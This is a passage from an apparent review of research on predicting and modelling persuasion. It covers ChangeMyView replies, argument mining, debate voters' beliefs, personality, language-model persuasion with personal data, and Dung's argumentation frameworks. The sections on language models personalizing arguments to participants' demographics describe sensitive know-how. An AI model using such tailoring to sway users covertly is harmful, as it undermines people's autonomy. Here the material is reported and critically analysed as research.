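Access to the original post accounts for a large part of the improvement. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that a reply's success depends on how it relates to the post. The best result, 64.5 percent with OpenAI's o3, is no better than the 65.1 percent that Tan and colleagues got from counting shared words in 2016. With only 807 pairs, the difference is too small to show which method is better. The neural network's advantage over plain averaging was statistically significant only for o3.

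Labruna and colleagues also divided the pairs by topic. Most of the language models were more accurate on food and religion than on politics and gender, where the researchers suggest opinions are more entrenched. For Gemma 3, the trained network's accuracy ranged from 69 percent on food and culture to 60 percent on economics and politics. But o3 was about equally accurate on all four topics, so the difference may depend as much on the models as on the debates.

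The method also predicted readers' final ratings in the Anthropic data with a typical error of 0.82 points, compared with about 1.5 when the researchers asked language models for the rating directly. However, most of those readers changed their rating by one point or not at all, so a program that predicted no change for anyone might do nearly as well. Labruna and colleagues do not report that comparison.

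### Why a predictor need not be a cause

Tan and colleagues state that they do not claim a causal explanation for any of their findings. A made-up example shows why. Suppose 100 people who know a subject well and 100 who do not each write a reply. Of the knowledgeable people, 80 include a link, compared with 20 of the others. Links have no effect on the poster. Knowledgeable people win a delta 30 percent of the time and the others 10 percent, whether or not they include a link. Replies with links would still win a delta 26 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for replies without them, because knowledgeable people wrote most of the replies with links.

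| | Replies with a link | Replies without a link |
|---|---|---|
| By knowledgeable people | 80, of which 24 win | 20, of which 6 win |
| By others | 20, of which 2 win | 80, of which 8 win |
| All | 100, of which 26 win | 100, of which 14 win |

Replies with links win almost twice as often as replies without them, so a model can use links to predict which replies win. But adding a link to a weak reply would not help it. Comparing two replies to the same post does not isolate the effect of links, because the replies still have different authors.

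A listener's interest can also affect what the persuader says, as may have happened with practical information in the charity conversations. The total number of words a challenger writes in an exchange predicts success better than the length of the first reply does, perhaps because challengers write more when the poster already shows interest.

Randomized experiments can separate these possibilities. The experiments most relevant to links tested the effect of naming sources and found a small average benefit. Links themselves may therefore help a little, but probably less than their success on ChangeMyView suggests.

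Saenger, Hinck and colleagues (2024) combine prediction with this kind of test in *AutoPersuade*. They collected a large set of arguments for veganism and people's evaluations of them, then fitted a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Unlike an ordinary topic model, theirs is designed to find topics that account for how persuasive the texts are as well as what they are about. The fitted model predicts how persuasive a new argument will be and estimates the effect of including more of a given topic. They checked both uses in further studies with people.

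This is closer to advice that a writer could use, because a campaign can choose which topics to raise but cannot give its writers more knowledge. But it is hard to change one property of a text without changing others. An argument that says more about animal suffering is likely to be more emotional and to say less about health. Tan and colleagues' best predictor has the same problem. Apart from using synonyms, the second resident can share fewer words with the shopkeeper's post only by making a different point, and that point may be what persuades.

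## Argument structure and the course of a discussion

Most models of wording do not record which sentence of a reply is the claim, which sentences support it, or whether the reply came first or tenth in the discussion. Adding this information usually improves predictions, but rarely by more than a few percentage points.

### Finding the argument in a short reply

Argument mining programs find the parts of an argument in steps. Suppose a resident answers the shopkeeper, who fears that a lower speed limit would hurt the shop:

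"I agree that shops need passing trade, but I think a lower limit would bring you customers, because people walk more where traffic is slow. My sister's café has been busier since the limit on her street went down to 30."

A program first cuts the text into segments that each make one point. It then labels each segment as a claim, a premise or neither, sometimes with a narrower type. Finally, it links each premise to the claim it supports. A careful person might produce this result:

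| | Segment | Label | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I agree that shops need passing trade, | Claim (agreement) | |
| 2 | but I think that a lower limit would bring you customers, | Claim (prediction) | |
| 3 | because people walk more where traffic is slow. | Premise (reasoning) | 2 |
| 4 | My sister's café has been busier since her street went down to 30. | Premise (example) | 2 |

A program can make mistakes at every step. Sudharsan and Pacheco (2025), in *Cross-Domain Persuasion Detection with Argumentative Features*, split texts into sentences and then split the sentences at seven connecting words, including "but", "because" and "since". Their rule would cut segment 4 in two, although "since" marks time here, not a reason. The first half, "My sister's café has been busier", contains nothing about speed limits, so a program might not link it to anything.

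In *Changing Views*, Dutta, Das and Chakraborty (2019) first label segments using simple rules. Whatever follows "I think that" is a claim, and whatever follows "because" or "but" is a premise. Segment 2 follows both "but" and "I think that", so the rules label it both a premise and a claim. For segments that no rule covers, they compare the sequence of words and parts of speech with those of already labelled segments.

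Links are harder to find, because people often leave out the connecting words. In an example from Guo's *Understanding Interaction and Persuasion in Online Argumentative Discussions*, one person writes that a loving, all-powerful god could not coexist with evil, and another answers that karma explains the evil, without a "but" or "however" to mark the disagreement. Shared words are not a reliable guide either, since two sentences about cooperating with Donald Trump may have no direct bearing on each other. Hidey, Musi and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing the Semantic Types of Claims and Premises*, assumed that each premise supports the most recent claim, which was right for 75 percent of the 100 pairs they checked. This assumption works for the resident's reply, but it would fail if the reply mentioned the sister's café first.

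*AMPERSAND* (Chakrabarty, Hidey and colleagues, 2020) models the links between different people's posts in a discussion together with the structure inside each post.

Even people disagree about the labels. Hidey and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa, and found 0.63 for claims, 0.65 for premises and 0.73 for types of premise, but only 0.46 for types of claim. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (2025) tested four language models on 17 datasets and found that they relied on content words and performed markedly worse on datasets they had not been trained on. A model trained on debates about school uniforms might, for example, learn to treat the word "uniform" as a sign of an argument.

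### Which claims and premises go with success

Hidey and colleagues studied 78 ChangeMyView exchanges between a poster and a single challenger, half of which had ended with a delta. Eight students marked the claims and premises, and crowd workers then classified them. The workers placed each premise under one or more of Aristotle's three headings. They labelled each claim as an agreement, a disagreement, an interpretation (an explanation or prediction), or a rational or emotional evaluation (a judgment that something is good or bad).

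Rational evaluations, such as "His political program is very solid", made up 9 percent of what successful challengers wrote and 14 percent for unsuccessful ones. Successful challengers more often combined logos and pathos in one premise (23 percent against 17), and more often opened by agreeing with something, as the resident does. Hidey and colleagues suggest that evaluations are easy to dispute because people have different standards, and that interpretations backed by evidence anyone can check are harder to dispute.

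These differences are tentative because the statistical tests treated every claim and premise as a separate observation, although many came from the same exchange. A few long exchanges could therefore account for part of the result. Hidey and colleagues also did not test whether the types improve predictions.

*Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (Li, Durmus and Cardie, 2020) tests whether argument structure helps predict who wins a debate, using 2,606 debates from debate.org. The winner is the side that more voters credited with the more convincing arguments, so the label records convincingness and not a change of mind. An existing program sorted the debaters' sentences into policies, values, facts, testimony and references, and predicted which sentences supported which. A neural network given this information along with the text predicted the winner 77.3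 percent of the time, compared with 75.3 percent for the same network without the structure. Always choosing the side that wins more often would have been right 62.6 percent of the time.

The sequence of sentence types was the most useful part. Removing it lowered performance by 1.1 points, compared with 0.4 for the links and 0.3 for the overall shape of the argument. The links may have helped less only because programs are worse at finding them than at recognising sentence types.

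Winning debaters used more testimony, particularly next to a value judgment, and losing debaters used more statements of policy. But a program labelled the sentences, and when Li and colleagues had two people label each of 1,098 sentences, the program's label matched at least one of theirs only about 64 percent of the time. In one debate, it labelled a complaint that the opponent had "failed to address the issue" as testimony, perhaps because the sentence began with "I appreciate". Some of the apparent benefit of testimony about personal experience may therefore come from writing in the first person.

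### Whether the order of sentences matters

A reply that concedes a point before attacking may persuade where the same sentences in another order would not. Hidey and McKeown (2018), in *Persuasive Influence Detection*, tested how much order matters on ChangeMyView, without labelling claims and premises. They represented each sentence by its words, the kinds of events and relations it mentions, and its connection to the previous sentence, such as cause or concession. An LSTM then processed the sentences in order.

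Using everything each challenger had written in the exchange, Hidey and McKeown predicted the winners of Tan and colleagues' matched pairs.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | 62.3% |
| LSTM with words only | 70.8% |
| LSTM with words, events and connections | 71.5% |
| The same, with the original post and word overlap | 71.9% |

Most of the improvement came from replacing the bag of words with an LSTM. Explicit information about events and connections added only 0.7 points. When the models were given only each challenger's first reply, the fullest version was right 69.0 percent of the time, compared with 65.2 percent for word overlap and the 64.5 percent that Labruna and colleagues got from a language model eight years later.

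To isolate the effect of sentence order, Hidey and McKeown replaced the LSTM with an average of the sentences. On a separate task, judging whether a single challenger had won a delta, AUC fell from 0.755 to 0.732. They conclude that order is crucial, but removing the LSTM also simplifies the network, which might make it do worse regardless of order. Training the full network on shuffled sentences would be a cleaner test.

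They also asked crowd workers to judge 200 discussions, spending at least five minutes on each. A majority vote of three workers identified the winning argument 55 percent of the time, while a version of the model was right 72 percent of the time on the same discussions. But the paper's breakdown by topic implies an average of about 69 percent for the workers, so it is unclear how far the model beat them.

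### Moving to a new setting

People make claims and support them both in court and on internet forums, even though the two settings share little vocabulary. Labels for the parts of an argument might therefore help a model trained in one setting make predictions in another. Sudharsan and Pacheco tested this with ChangeMyView replies, arguments before the US Supreme Court (counted as successful if that side won the case) and the Anthropic data. They put markers in front of each segment to show whether it was a claim or a premise, and in some versions also its type.

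The table gives F1 scores for RoBERTa. F1 combines the share of a model's positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Trained on | Tested on | Text only | With claims and premises marked | With types as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView | ChangeMyView | 0.570 | 0.570 | 0.561 |
| ChangeMyView | Supreme Court | 0.311 | 0.377 | 0.331 |
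| ChangeMyView | Anthropic | 0.292 | 0.319 | 0.344 |
| Supreme Court | Supreme Court | 0.689 | 0.698 | 0.686 |
| Supreme Court | ChangeMyView | 0.172 | 0.197 | 0.194 |
| Supreme Court | Anthropic | 0.263 | 0.310 | 0.272 |

The markers made almost no difference when the model was tested in the setting it was trained on, but they helped in every transfer to a new setting. Scores after transfer were still very low. The model had to label each text successful, unsuccessful or neutral. If these labels were equally common in the test data and the scores are averages over them, random guessing would score about 0.33, and giving every text the same label would score about 0.17. The model trained on Supreme Court data scored barely above the same-label baseline on ChangeMyView.

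It is also unclear why the markers helped. The program that assigned the types had learned them from ChangeMyView, and on a small hand-labelled sample its F1 was only 0.37 for the Supreme Court and 0.23 for the Anthropic data. The markers may have helped simply by showing where segments begin, which a test with random labels could check. Sudharsan and Pacheco also trained the models with markers for five passes through the data and the text-only models for three, so longer training may explain part of the gain. When they gave the markers to Llama 3.1, a language model they prompted without further training, its score rose slightly on ChangeMyView and fell on the other two datasets.

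Better labels for rhetorical strategies may make persuasiveness easier to predict. *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling* (2025) describes classifiers that learned to recognise causal, empirical, emotional and moral arguments from debates that language models had written and labelled. These classifiers worked well across topics, and adding their labels improved the predictions.

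### Finding the vulnerable part of a view

A reply can refute one of the poster's sentences without affecting the poster's view if the view doesn't depend on that sentence. *Attentive Interaction Model* (Jo, Poddar and colleagues, 2018) describes a poster who called DNA tests worthless, partly because one had shown the poster's mother to be a quarter black. A challenger who explained how the tests work and where they can go wrong won a delta, but another who disputed the inference about the mother's ancestry did not.

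Jo and colleagues built a neural network to find the sentences worth addressing. It gives each sentence i of the original post a vulnerability score g_i and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

a_i = exp(g_i) / Σ_k exp(g_k)

The network also compares every sentence of the post with every sentence j of the reply. This produces interaction scores v_ij, which can capture relations such as disagreement or a shared topic. For each sentence of the post, it keeps the highest score that any sentence of the reply achieves, then adds these up using the weights:

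u = Σ_i a_i · max_j v_ij

The network uses u, usually together with the words of the reply, to estimate the probability that the reply wins a delta. It learns the vulnerability scores from data on which replies won deltas, without labels marking the vulnerable sentences.

Suppose the shopkeeper's post has two sentences, "A lower limit would hurt my shop" with a vulnerability score of 1, and "I have been on Mill Road for twenty years" with a score of −1. Their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. One reply has an interaction score of 0.8 with the first sentence and 0.1 with the second, which gives u = 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.1 ≈ 0.72. A reply with the same two scores the other way round gets only 0.18. (The real network uses several kinds of interaction, so u is a list of numbers.)

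Jo and colleagues trained the network on the seven topics where posters awarded deltas most readily, including food and computer games. Only about 4 percent of the replies in the training data had won a delta. On new discussions of the same topics, the network reached an AUC of 0.720, compared with 0.709 for a regression that used only the reply's words and short phrases. Without the vulnerability weights, the network's AUC was 0.695. On 13 other topics, the network did no better than the regression (0.694 against 0.696), perhaps because views on food and views on government are vulnerable for different reasons.

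To check the weights, Jo and colleagues took one successful and one unsuccessful reply to each of 30 posts and had someone mark the two sentences of the post that each reply addressed. The sentences that successful replies addressed had higher weights on average. But in most cases the network had learned to favour ordinary sentences over punctuation, bullet points and irrelevant remarks, and a reply that addresses the topic probably does better than one that doesn't. The result therefore does not establish that the network identifies weak reasoning.

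In a conversation, a persuader can also ask what the other person's view depends on. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a small language model that learned to persuade through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The model opened with questions about the persuadee's concerns and priorities about 80 percent of the time, then moved on to detailed plans and requests for a commitment, without being told to proceed in stages. On ChangeMyView, by contrast, Jo and colleagues found that replies with questions were less likely to win a delta. One reason may be that a reply that is mostly a question gives the poster no new argument to reward.

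### Early, persistent and numerous challengers

The outcome of a reply also depends on what happened earlier in the discussion. Tan and colleagues examined this in the forum's busier discussions.

Where ten or more people challenged a post, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Early challengers also did better among people taking part for the first time, which suggests that the gap is not only due to experienced users seeing new posts sooner. People who already know a good answer, including newcomers, may also post sooner, in which case being early would not itself make a reply more persuasive. It would if early challengers benefit from making the obvious points first, or if the poster has stopped reading by the time the tenth reply arrives. A forum could test whether timing matters by delaying some replies for a random number of hours.

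Timing was a weak predictor in the matched pairs, where choosing by order of entry was right only 54.3 percent of the time.

Early challengers may also contribute to a change of view for which someone else gets the delta. Guo, Zhang and Singh (2020) describe a poster who thought random encounters were a bad feature of video games. One challenger said that players liked them, and the poster ignored this. After others argued about whether the encounters were addictive, someone repeated that some people enjoy them, and the poster's view changed. The earlier comments may have made the poster more receptive to the last one. If this happens often, deltas understate the influence of people who join early.

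A challenger's chance of earning a delta first rose with the number of replies they exchanged with the poster, then fell. Only about one in 3,000 exchanges with five replies from the challenger succeeded, and none of the 129 longer ones did. Tan and colleagues suggest that a few replies signal the poster's interest, while many may signal futile insistence.

But a decline would appear even if persistence did no harm, because successful exchanges tend to end early. Suppose 1,000 challengers each argue with a different poster, but only 300 of the posters are open to persuasion. Each reply has a 30 percent chance of persuading an open poster, however many came before it, and nobody gives up. The first reply succeeds in 90 of the 1,000 exchanges, or 9 percent. By the fifth reply, only about 72 of the 772 remaining posters are open to persuasion, so it succeeds in about 22 exchanges, or 3 percent.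 The fall on ChangeMyView was much steeper, so this explanation works only if open posters usually change their minds within the first few replies, or if long arguments also put people off.

The effect of having several challengers depends on whether they make separate arguments or join the same one. Posters were more likely to change their view when more people challenged it across the whole post, although each additional challenger increased the likelihood by less. Chance alone could produce this pattern. If each challenger independently had a 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 23 percent with five challengers, 40 percent with ten and 64 percent with twenty.

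Within a single branch of the discussion (one direct reply to the post and everything below it), several challengers did worse than one. Tan and colleagues compared branches with the same number of replies, from two to four. The additional challengers may have repeated a point or contradicted one another, or a weak opening reply may have attracted them. The comparison also favours single challengers because people rarely answer themselves. A branch with one challenger and three replies therefore almost certainly includes a response from the poster, while three challengers can write all three replies without the poster taking part.

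## The audience and the source

The resident's letter may persuade a councillor with a child at the school but not the shopkeeper. A model given only the text has to make the same prediction for both readers. To improve these predictions, researchers need facts about the people who write and read the arguments.

### What voters already believed

Durmus and Cardie used the profiles of debate.org users, which list their ideologies and positions on controversial issues, to predict how individual voters would judge a debate. They compared how well this information and the debaters' wording predicted those judgments.

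They coded beliefs in two ways. The first records whether a voter and a debater give the same ideology, for example whether both call themselves conservative. The second compares their positions on the issues. Each answer (for, against, no opinion or undecided) becomes four digits, with a 1 for the chosen answer and a 0 for the rest, and the digits for all the issues form one long vector. The similarity between a voter v and a debater d is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

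similarity = (v · d) / (|v| |d|)

With this coding, the formula gives the share of issues on which the two people chose the same answer. If they agree on 30 issues out of 40, the similarity is 30 / (√40 × √40) = 0.75. One drawback is that, on abortion, an undecided person and an opponent count as equally far from a supporter.

Durmus and Cardie set two tasks. The first was to predict which debater had convinced a voter. It used debaters with different religious ideologies, such as an atheist and a Christian, and voters who shared one debater's ideology and had changed their stance. The second was to predict whether a voter had given more points to a conservative debater or a liberal one. Voters could award up to seven points, including three for the more convincing arguments, and this task did not require them to have changed their minds.

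| Task and topics | Always guessing the more common side | Voter's beliefs | Wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who convinced the voter? (religion) | 56.1% | 65.4% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| Who convinced the voter? (all topics) | 57.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% | 65.7% |
| Who got more points? (politics) | 50.9% | 80.4% | 59.6% | 81.8% |
| Who got more points? (all topics) | 51.8% | 74.0% | 56.9% | 75.2% |

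Voters' beliefs predicted the points they gave far better than the debaters' wording did. When voters disagree about a debate, a model that uses only the wording must be wrong about some of them. On political topics, even a perfect model of this kind would have been right only 75.4 percent of the time. Durmus and Cardie did better by taking into account which debater shared the voter's ideology.

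Among voters who changed their stance, beliefs had a much smaller advantage, or none. This may be because the first task leaves out everyone who supported the same side before and after the debate. But the two tasks involve different ideologies, which could also explain the difference.

Some features of wording predicted success on their own but no longer improved predictions once the model included voters' beliefs. These were personal pronouns on religious topics, length on political ones, and politeness and modal verbs (such as "should") in the points task across all topics. The mix of users could produce this effect, since the site had more self-described conservatives (2,603) than liberals (1,900). If, hypothetically, conservatives also wrote longer arguments and voters favoured their own side, longer arguments would win more votes even if no voter cared about length.

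These results could arise even if the voters were fair. A Christian may find a Christian debater's case stronger because it starts from premises they both accept. Formal models can represent this as a difference in how people rank values. But people also judge evidence unevenly. Durmus cites studies from 1979 and 1985 which found that people accept evidence for their own side at face value and scrutinise evidence against it.

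### Undecided listeners

Longpre and colleagues (2019) separated 4,360 votes by people who started out undecided from 2,642 by people who switched sides. The task was again to predict which debater had convinced the voter. Facts about the voters were more useful for predicting the votes of those who started out undecided. Someone with no opinion on a topic can still have an ideology that favours one of the debaters, while people who switch sides may be going against theirs.

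The best set of wording features also differed. For undecided voters it left out citations, references to the opponent and swear words, while for those who switched it left out subjective language, modal verbs and short phrases. Longpre and colleagues suggest that undecided voters respond more to content and decided voters more to style. This reading is doubtful because they count citing a source as style, although a source is often part of the evidence. The omitted features may also have been redundant, as the evidence features were in the Persuasion Index.

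### Personality

In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017), Lukin, Anand and colleagues tested whether different personalities respond to different kinds of argument. They gave 637 crowd workers a short questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits (openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). In the main experiment, workers marked their view of an issue such as the death penalty on a slider before and after reading a text. The text was either a balanced summary of both sides or an exchange between two forum users that annotators had rated as very factual or very emotional.

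| Text | Mean change, extreme starting view | Mean change, other starting views |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced summary | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Factual exchange | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Emotional exchange | 0.35 | 0.37 |

People who started near either end of the slider moved slightly less (0.43, against 0.51 overall). The summaries moved people more than the exchanges did, and factual exchanges did not differ significantly from emotional ones in their effect.

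Since the summaries argue for both sides, these averages presumably count movement in either direction. If so, anyone who placed the slider slightly differently the second time would count as having changed their view. Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the change came from such small differences in placement.

Lukin and colleagues then trained a program to predict whether a reader's opinion would shift strongly one way, strongly the other way, or only a little. Adding all five personality traits raised the F1 score from 0.44 to 0.56 for emotional exchanges, but only from 0.46 to 0.49 for factual ones and from 0.51 to 0.52 for summaries. Openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness each improved predictions for emotional exchanges on their own. Lukin and colleagues conclude that people high in these traits are more convinced by emotional arguments, but the improved predictions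 do not show this, because agreeableness, for example, would help just as much if agreeable people's opinions shifted less than others'.

A more recent study, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026), found that the people whom language models persuaded more easily tended to be more agreeable and extraverted, to trust language models more, and to have a higher need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy thinking. The link with need for cognition fits the elaboration likelihood model if the arguments were good, but about one in six conversational turns contained a fallacy, for people and models alike. Participants' convictions stayed fairly close to their initial opinions, even after repeated exposure to the models' arguments. These associations suggest that some people are easier to persuade than others, which is weaker than the title's claim that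 models can persuade only susceptible people.

### Predicting who can be moved

Tan and colleagues tried to use the wording of original posts on ChangeMyView to predict which posters might change their view. Such predictions could save challengers a lot of effort. In a pilot study, they showed annotators pairs of posts in which only one of the two posters later changed their view. The annotators picked the right post 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing.

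The researchers then trained a model on 10,743 posts and tested it on 1,529 later ones. They used only posts with at least ten challengers and at least one response from the poster, so a lack of attempts could not explain why a poster kept their view. Accuracy would be a poor measure, because about 70 percent of posters in busy discussions keep their view, and a program that always predicted no change would be right about 70 percent of the time.

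AUC, the measure from the previous two sections, avoids this problem because it depends only on how the model ranks pairs of posters, one who changed their view and one who did not:

AUC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose two posters who changed their view have scores of 0.6 and 0.3, and three who did not have scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Pairing each poster who changed their view with each who did not gives six pairs. The poster who changed their view has the higher score in four of them, because 0.6 is higher than all three scores in the other group and 0.3 is higher than one. The AUC is therefore 4/6, or 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ordering gives 1, however rare the persuadable posters are.

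Tan and colleagues' model reached an AUC of 0.54. Given one post by someone who changed their view and one by someone who didn't, it would correctly tell which was which 54 times in 100, hardly better than the annotators did. If about 30 percent of the posters in the test set changed their view, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.51 to 0.57.

The few signals the model detected are plausible. Posters who changed their view wrote "I" more and "we" less, used calmer words and set out their reasons in more paragraphs. Words such as "certain", "nothing" and "wrong" were associated with resistance to changing one's view, while "help" and "please" were associated with openness to it.

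The score may be low partly because everyone on the forum has volunteered to hear the other side, so the most stubborn people are missing from the data. The outcome also depends on whether anyone writes a good reply, and the original post contains no information about that.

### Personalization by language models

If listeners differ, knowing something about the listener should help a persuader. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having 900 people debate either another person or the language model GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Each participant argued for a randomly chosen side. Some opponents, both human and AI, received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

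The table compares the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent. The baseline is a human opponent without personal data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |

An 81 percent increase in the odds means that when GPT-4 with personal data and the human baseline were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64 percent of the time (1.81 / 2.81). In a simpler analysis, its lead was 0.36 points on the five-point scale, which would be 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

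But measuring the effect of personalization requires comparing GPT-4 with personal data to GPT-4 without it. These figures instead compare GPT-4 with a human baseline, and the two differ in more than their access to personal data. The article originally reported a statistically significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the data (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected the value to P = 0.07 in *Author Correction*, citing a calculation error. Personal data raised the odds by an estimated 49 percent, with a confidence interval from −3 to +128 percent, so the experiment leaves open whether personalization helped.

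A much larger study found a small but clear benefit. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had language models try to persuade British adults on political issues and pooled the results for three methods of personalization:

- adding the person's initial rating and their reasons for it to the model's prompt
- training the model on conversations that included personal data
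- using a reward model with access to personal data to choose among candidate replies

The second and third methods also used nine more facts about each person, including age, ideology, party and how important they thought the issue was. On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than 1 point. Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect of 8.5 points without personalization, so personalization made the effect about 5 percent larger.

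### Why the two estimates look so different

The two results may be compatible. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points and half of all people would end up above some point on the scale. Raising the average by 0.43 points would put about 50.6 percent of people above that point, which raises the odds of being above it by about 2 percent. That increase is within the interval of −3 to +128 percent in the corrected debate experiment.

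The debate experiment, with 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, was also far too small to detect such an effect. With the same standard deviation, an experiment would need about 76,000 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.43 points. Even if adjusting for people's initial ratings removed three-quarters of the variance, it would still need about 19,000 per group.

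If the benefit really was larger in the debates, the format might explain it. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages, so it had little chance to learn what mattered to its opponent. In the British study, conversations averaged seven turns, and a model without personal data could learn a lot by asking. The debaters also had to defend a side, and in every condition except personalized GPT-4 they tended to move towards that side. Personal data may help more against someone who is arguing the opposite case.

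The difference might come from how the models used personal data. The amount of data does not explain it, since the British study used more. A reward model can only choose among the replies it is given, and perhaps none of them suits the person particularly well. Salvi and colleagues, by contrast, told GPT-4 to build its arguments around the participant's characteristics. But the British study also tried a direct approach, adding people's own reasons to the prompt, and this did not produce a large benefit.

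If personal data mainly substitutes for asking questions, it should help most in a single written message. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested such messages in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* and found that those GPT-4 had tailored to their readers were no more persuasive than generic ones. Changing the number or choice of personal attributes made no difference. They suggest that the best case for a policy may be much the same for everyone, which fits Blumenau and Lauderdale's finding that arguments that did well in one group tended to do well in others. They also suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe, in which case later models might tailor messages better.

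Teeny and Matz warned against treating this result as conclusive. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed. They had tested one model with one prompting approach, and they expected other experiments to find some advantage.

A persuader can also tailor an argument to what someone believes instead of who they are. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports that belief fell by about 20 percent when GPT-4 Turbo held personalized, evidence-based conversations with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. This is the effect of the whole conversation, so it doesn't show how much the tailoring contributed. Answering a person's actual reasons may well be more persuasive than mentioning their age or party, but testing this would require a comparison with equally good evidence that doesn't address those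 reasons.

### The speaker's record and credibility

Tan and colleagues found that ChangeMyView members who had made more attempts to persuade others also had a higher success rate. To test whether practice was the reason, they divided the attempts of each member who had challenged at least 16 posts into four periods. The success rate did not rise over time. Good persuaders seem to stay on the forum longer, although members might instead improve and then choose harder posts.

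Durmus compared pairs of debate.org users who had taken part in the same number of debates. In each pair, one user had won at least 70 percent of their debates in the later part of their time on the site, and the other had won at most 30 percent. The task was to identify the more successful user. A second version used only pairs in which both users had done badly at first. The table gives F1 scores.

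| Information about the two users | All 2,154 pairs | 957 pairs who both started badly |
|---|---|---|
| Early success rate | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Beliefs and background shared with voters | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Network of who votes on whose debates | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The users' own language | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Social activity, networks and language | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Among users who started badly, the voting network was a better predictor than their language. This could mean that well-connected users learn from others or that audiences are more receptive to them. It could also mean that winning attracts voters, in which case the connections result from success.

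Experiments can separate the effect of the speaker from that of the argument by changing only the speaker. Durmus cites research in which listeners found fast talkers more credible and attractive speakers more persuasive, although neither quality affects whether a claim is true. In the experiment on the exam for seniors, an expert source mattered mainly to students whom the exam would not affect, so a surgeon's signature on the resident's letter should help most with councillors who never use Mill Road.

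### Arguing with a machine

In Salvi and colleagues' debates, participants who thought they were facing an AI moved further towards their opponent's view than those who thought they were facing a person (37 percent higher odds, confidence interval 3 to 83 percent). This is only a correlation, so the belief may not have caused the difference. People may find it easier to concede a point to a machine, or a well-written argument may both persuade them and make them suspect that a machine wrote it.

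*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that varied whether participants were told they were talking to an AI or another person. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's initial position. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

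In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Many said that it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that people see little point in arguing with an AI, and that arguing less makes them more open to its position. The elaboration likelihood model would also predict more persuasion when people produce fewer counterarguments. However, people who find an argument convincing also have less reason to argue back, so less arguing could be partly a result of persuasion. An experiment could test Tomaino's explanation by telling some participants that the AI changes its position when it hears a good argument. If the explanation is right, they should argue more and be persuaded less.

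People may also be more willing to change their minds about when to exercise than about abortion or immigration. Both studies concern conversations, in which participants could reply, but a reader of the resident's letter has nobody to argue with. These results therefore do not show whether labelling the letter "written by AI" would make it less persuasive.

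## Formal models of a person being persuaded

A statistical model trained on deltas may predict that a reply will change the shopkeeper's mind without representing anything the shopkeeper thinks. A formal model instead starts from an assumption about how people reason, then derives what someone who reasons that way would accept. Some formal models represent a dispute as a graph of arguments, some represent belief as a probability, and a few do both. Somebody has to supply inputs, such as a list of counterarguments or a ranking of values, before any of these models can predict anything.

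### Which arguments survive attack

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduced the best-known graph model, the argumentation framework. Each node is an argument, and each arrow runs from an argument to one it attacks. The content of the arguments plays no part in calculating which ones are acceptable.

Three arguments about Mill Road form a chain:

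- A: A lower limit will protect children, because cars will pass the school crossing more slowly.
- B: Cars will not slow down, because drivers already ignore the limit of 50.
- C: Drivers will obey the new limit, because the council will install speed cameras with it.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. By attacking B, C defends A. In general, a set of arguments S defends an argument if S attacks everything that attacks it. Let F(S) be all the arguments that S defends. To find the grounded extension, the set of arguments that a cautious reasoner would accept, start with no arguments and apply F until nothing changes:

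F(∅) = {C}, because nothing attacks C

F({C}) = {A, C}, because C defends A

F({A, C}) = {A, C}

The grounded extension is {A, C}, so the cautious reasoner accepts A and C and rejects B. Before anyone mentioned cameras, the grounded extension was {B}, so one new argument reversed the verdict. This fits Dung's guiding principle, the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best.

In some disputes, every argument is attacked by another. In a standard example, one argument is that Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the other is that he was not a pacifist, because he was a Republican. Each argument attacks the other, so the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defines preferred extensions, which are the largest sets of arguments that do not attack one another and that together defend every member of the set. This example has two preferred extensions, each containing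 one of the arguments, and the graph gives no reason to choose between them.

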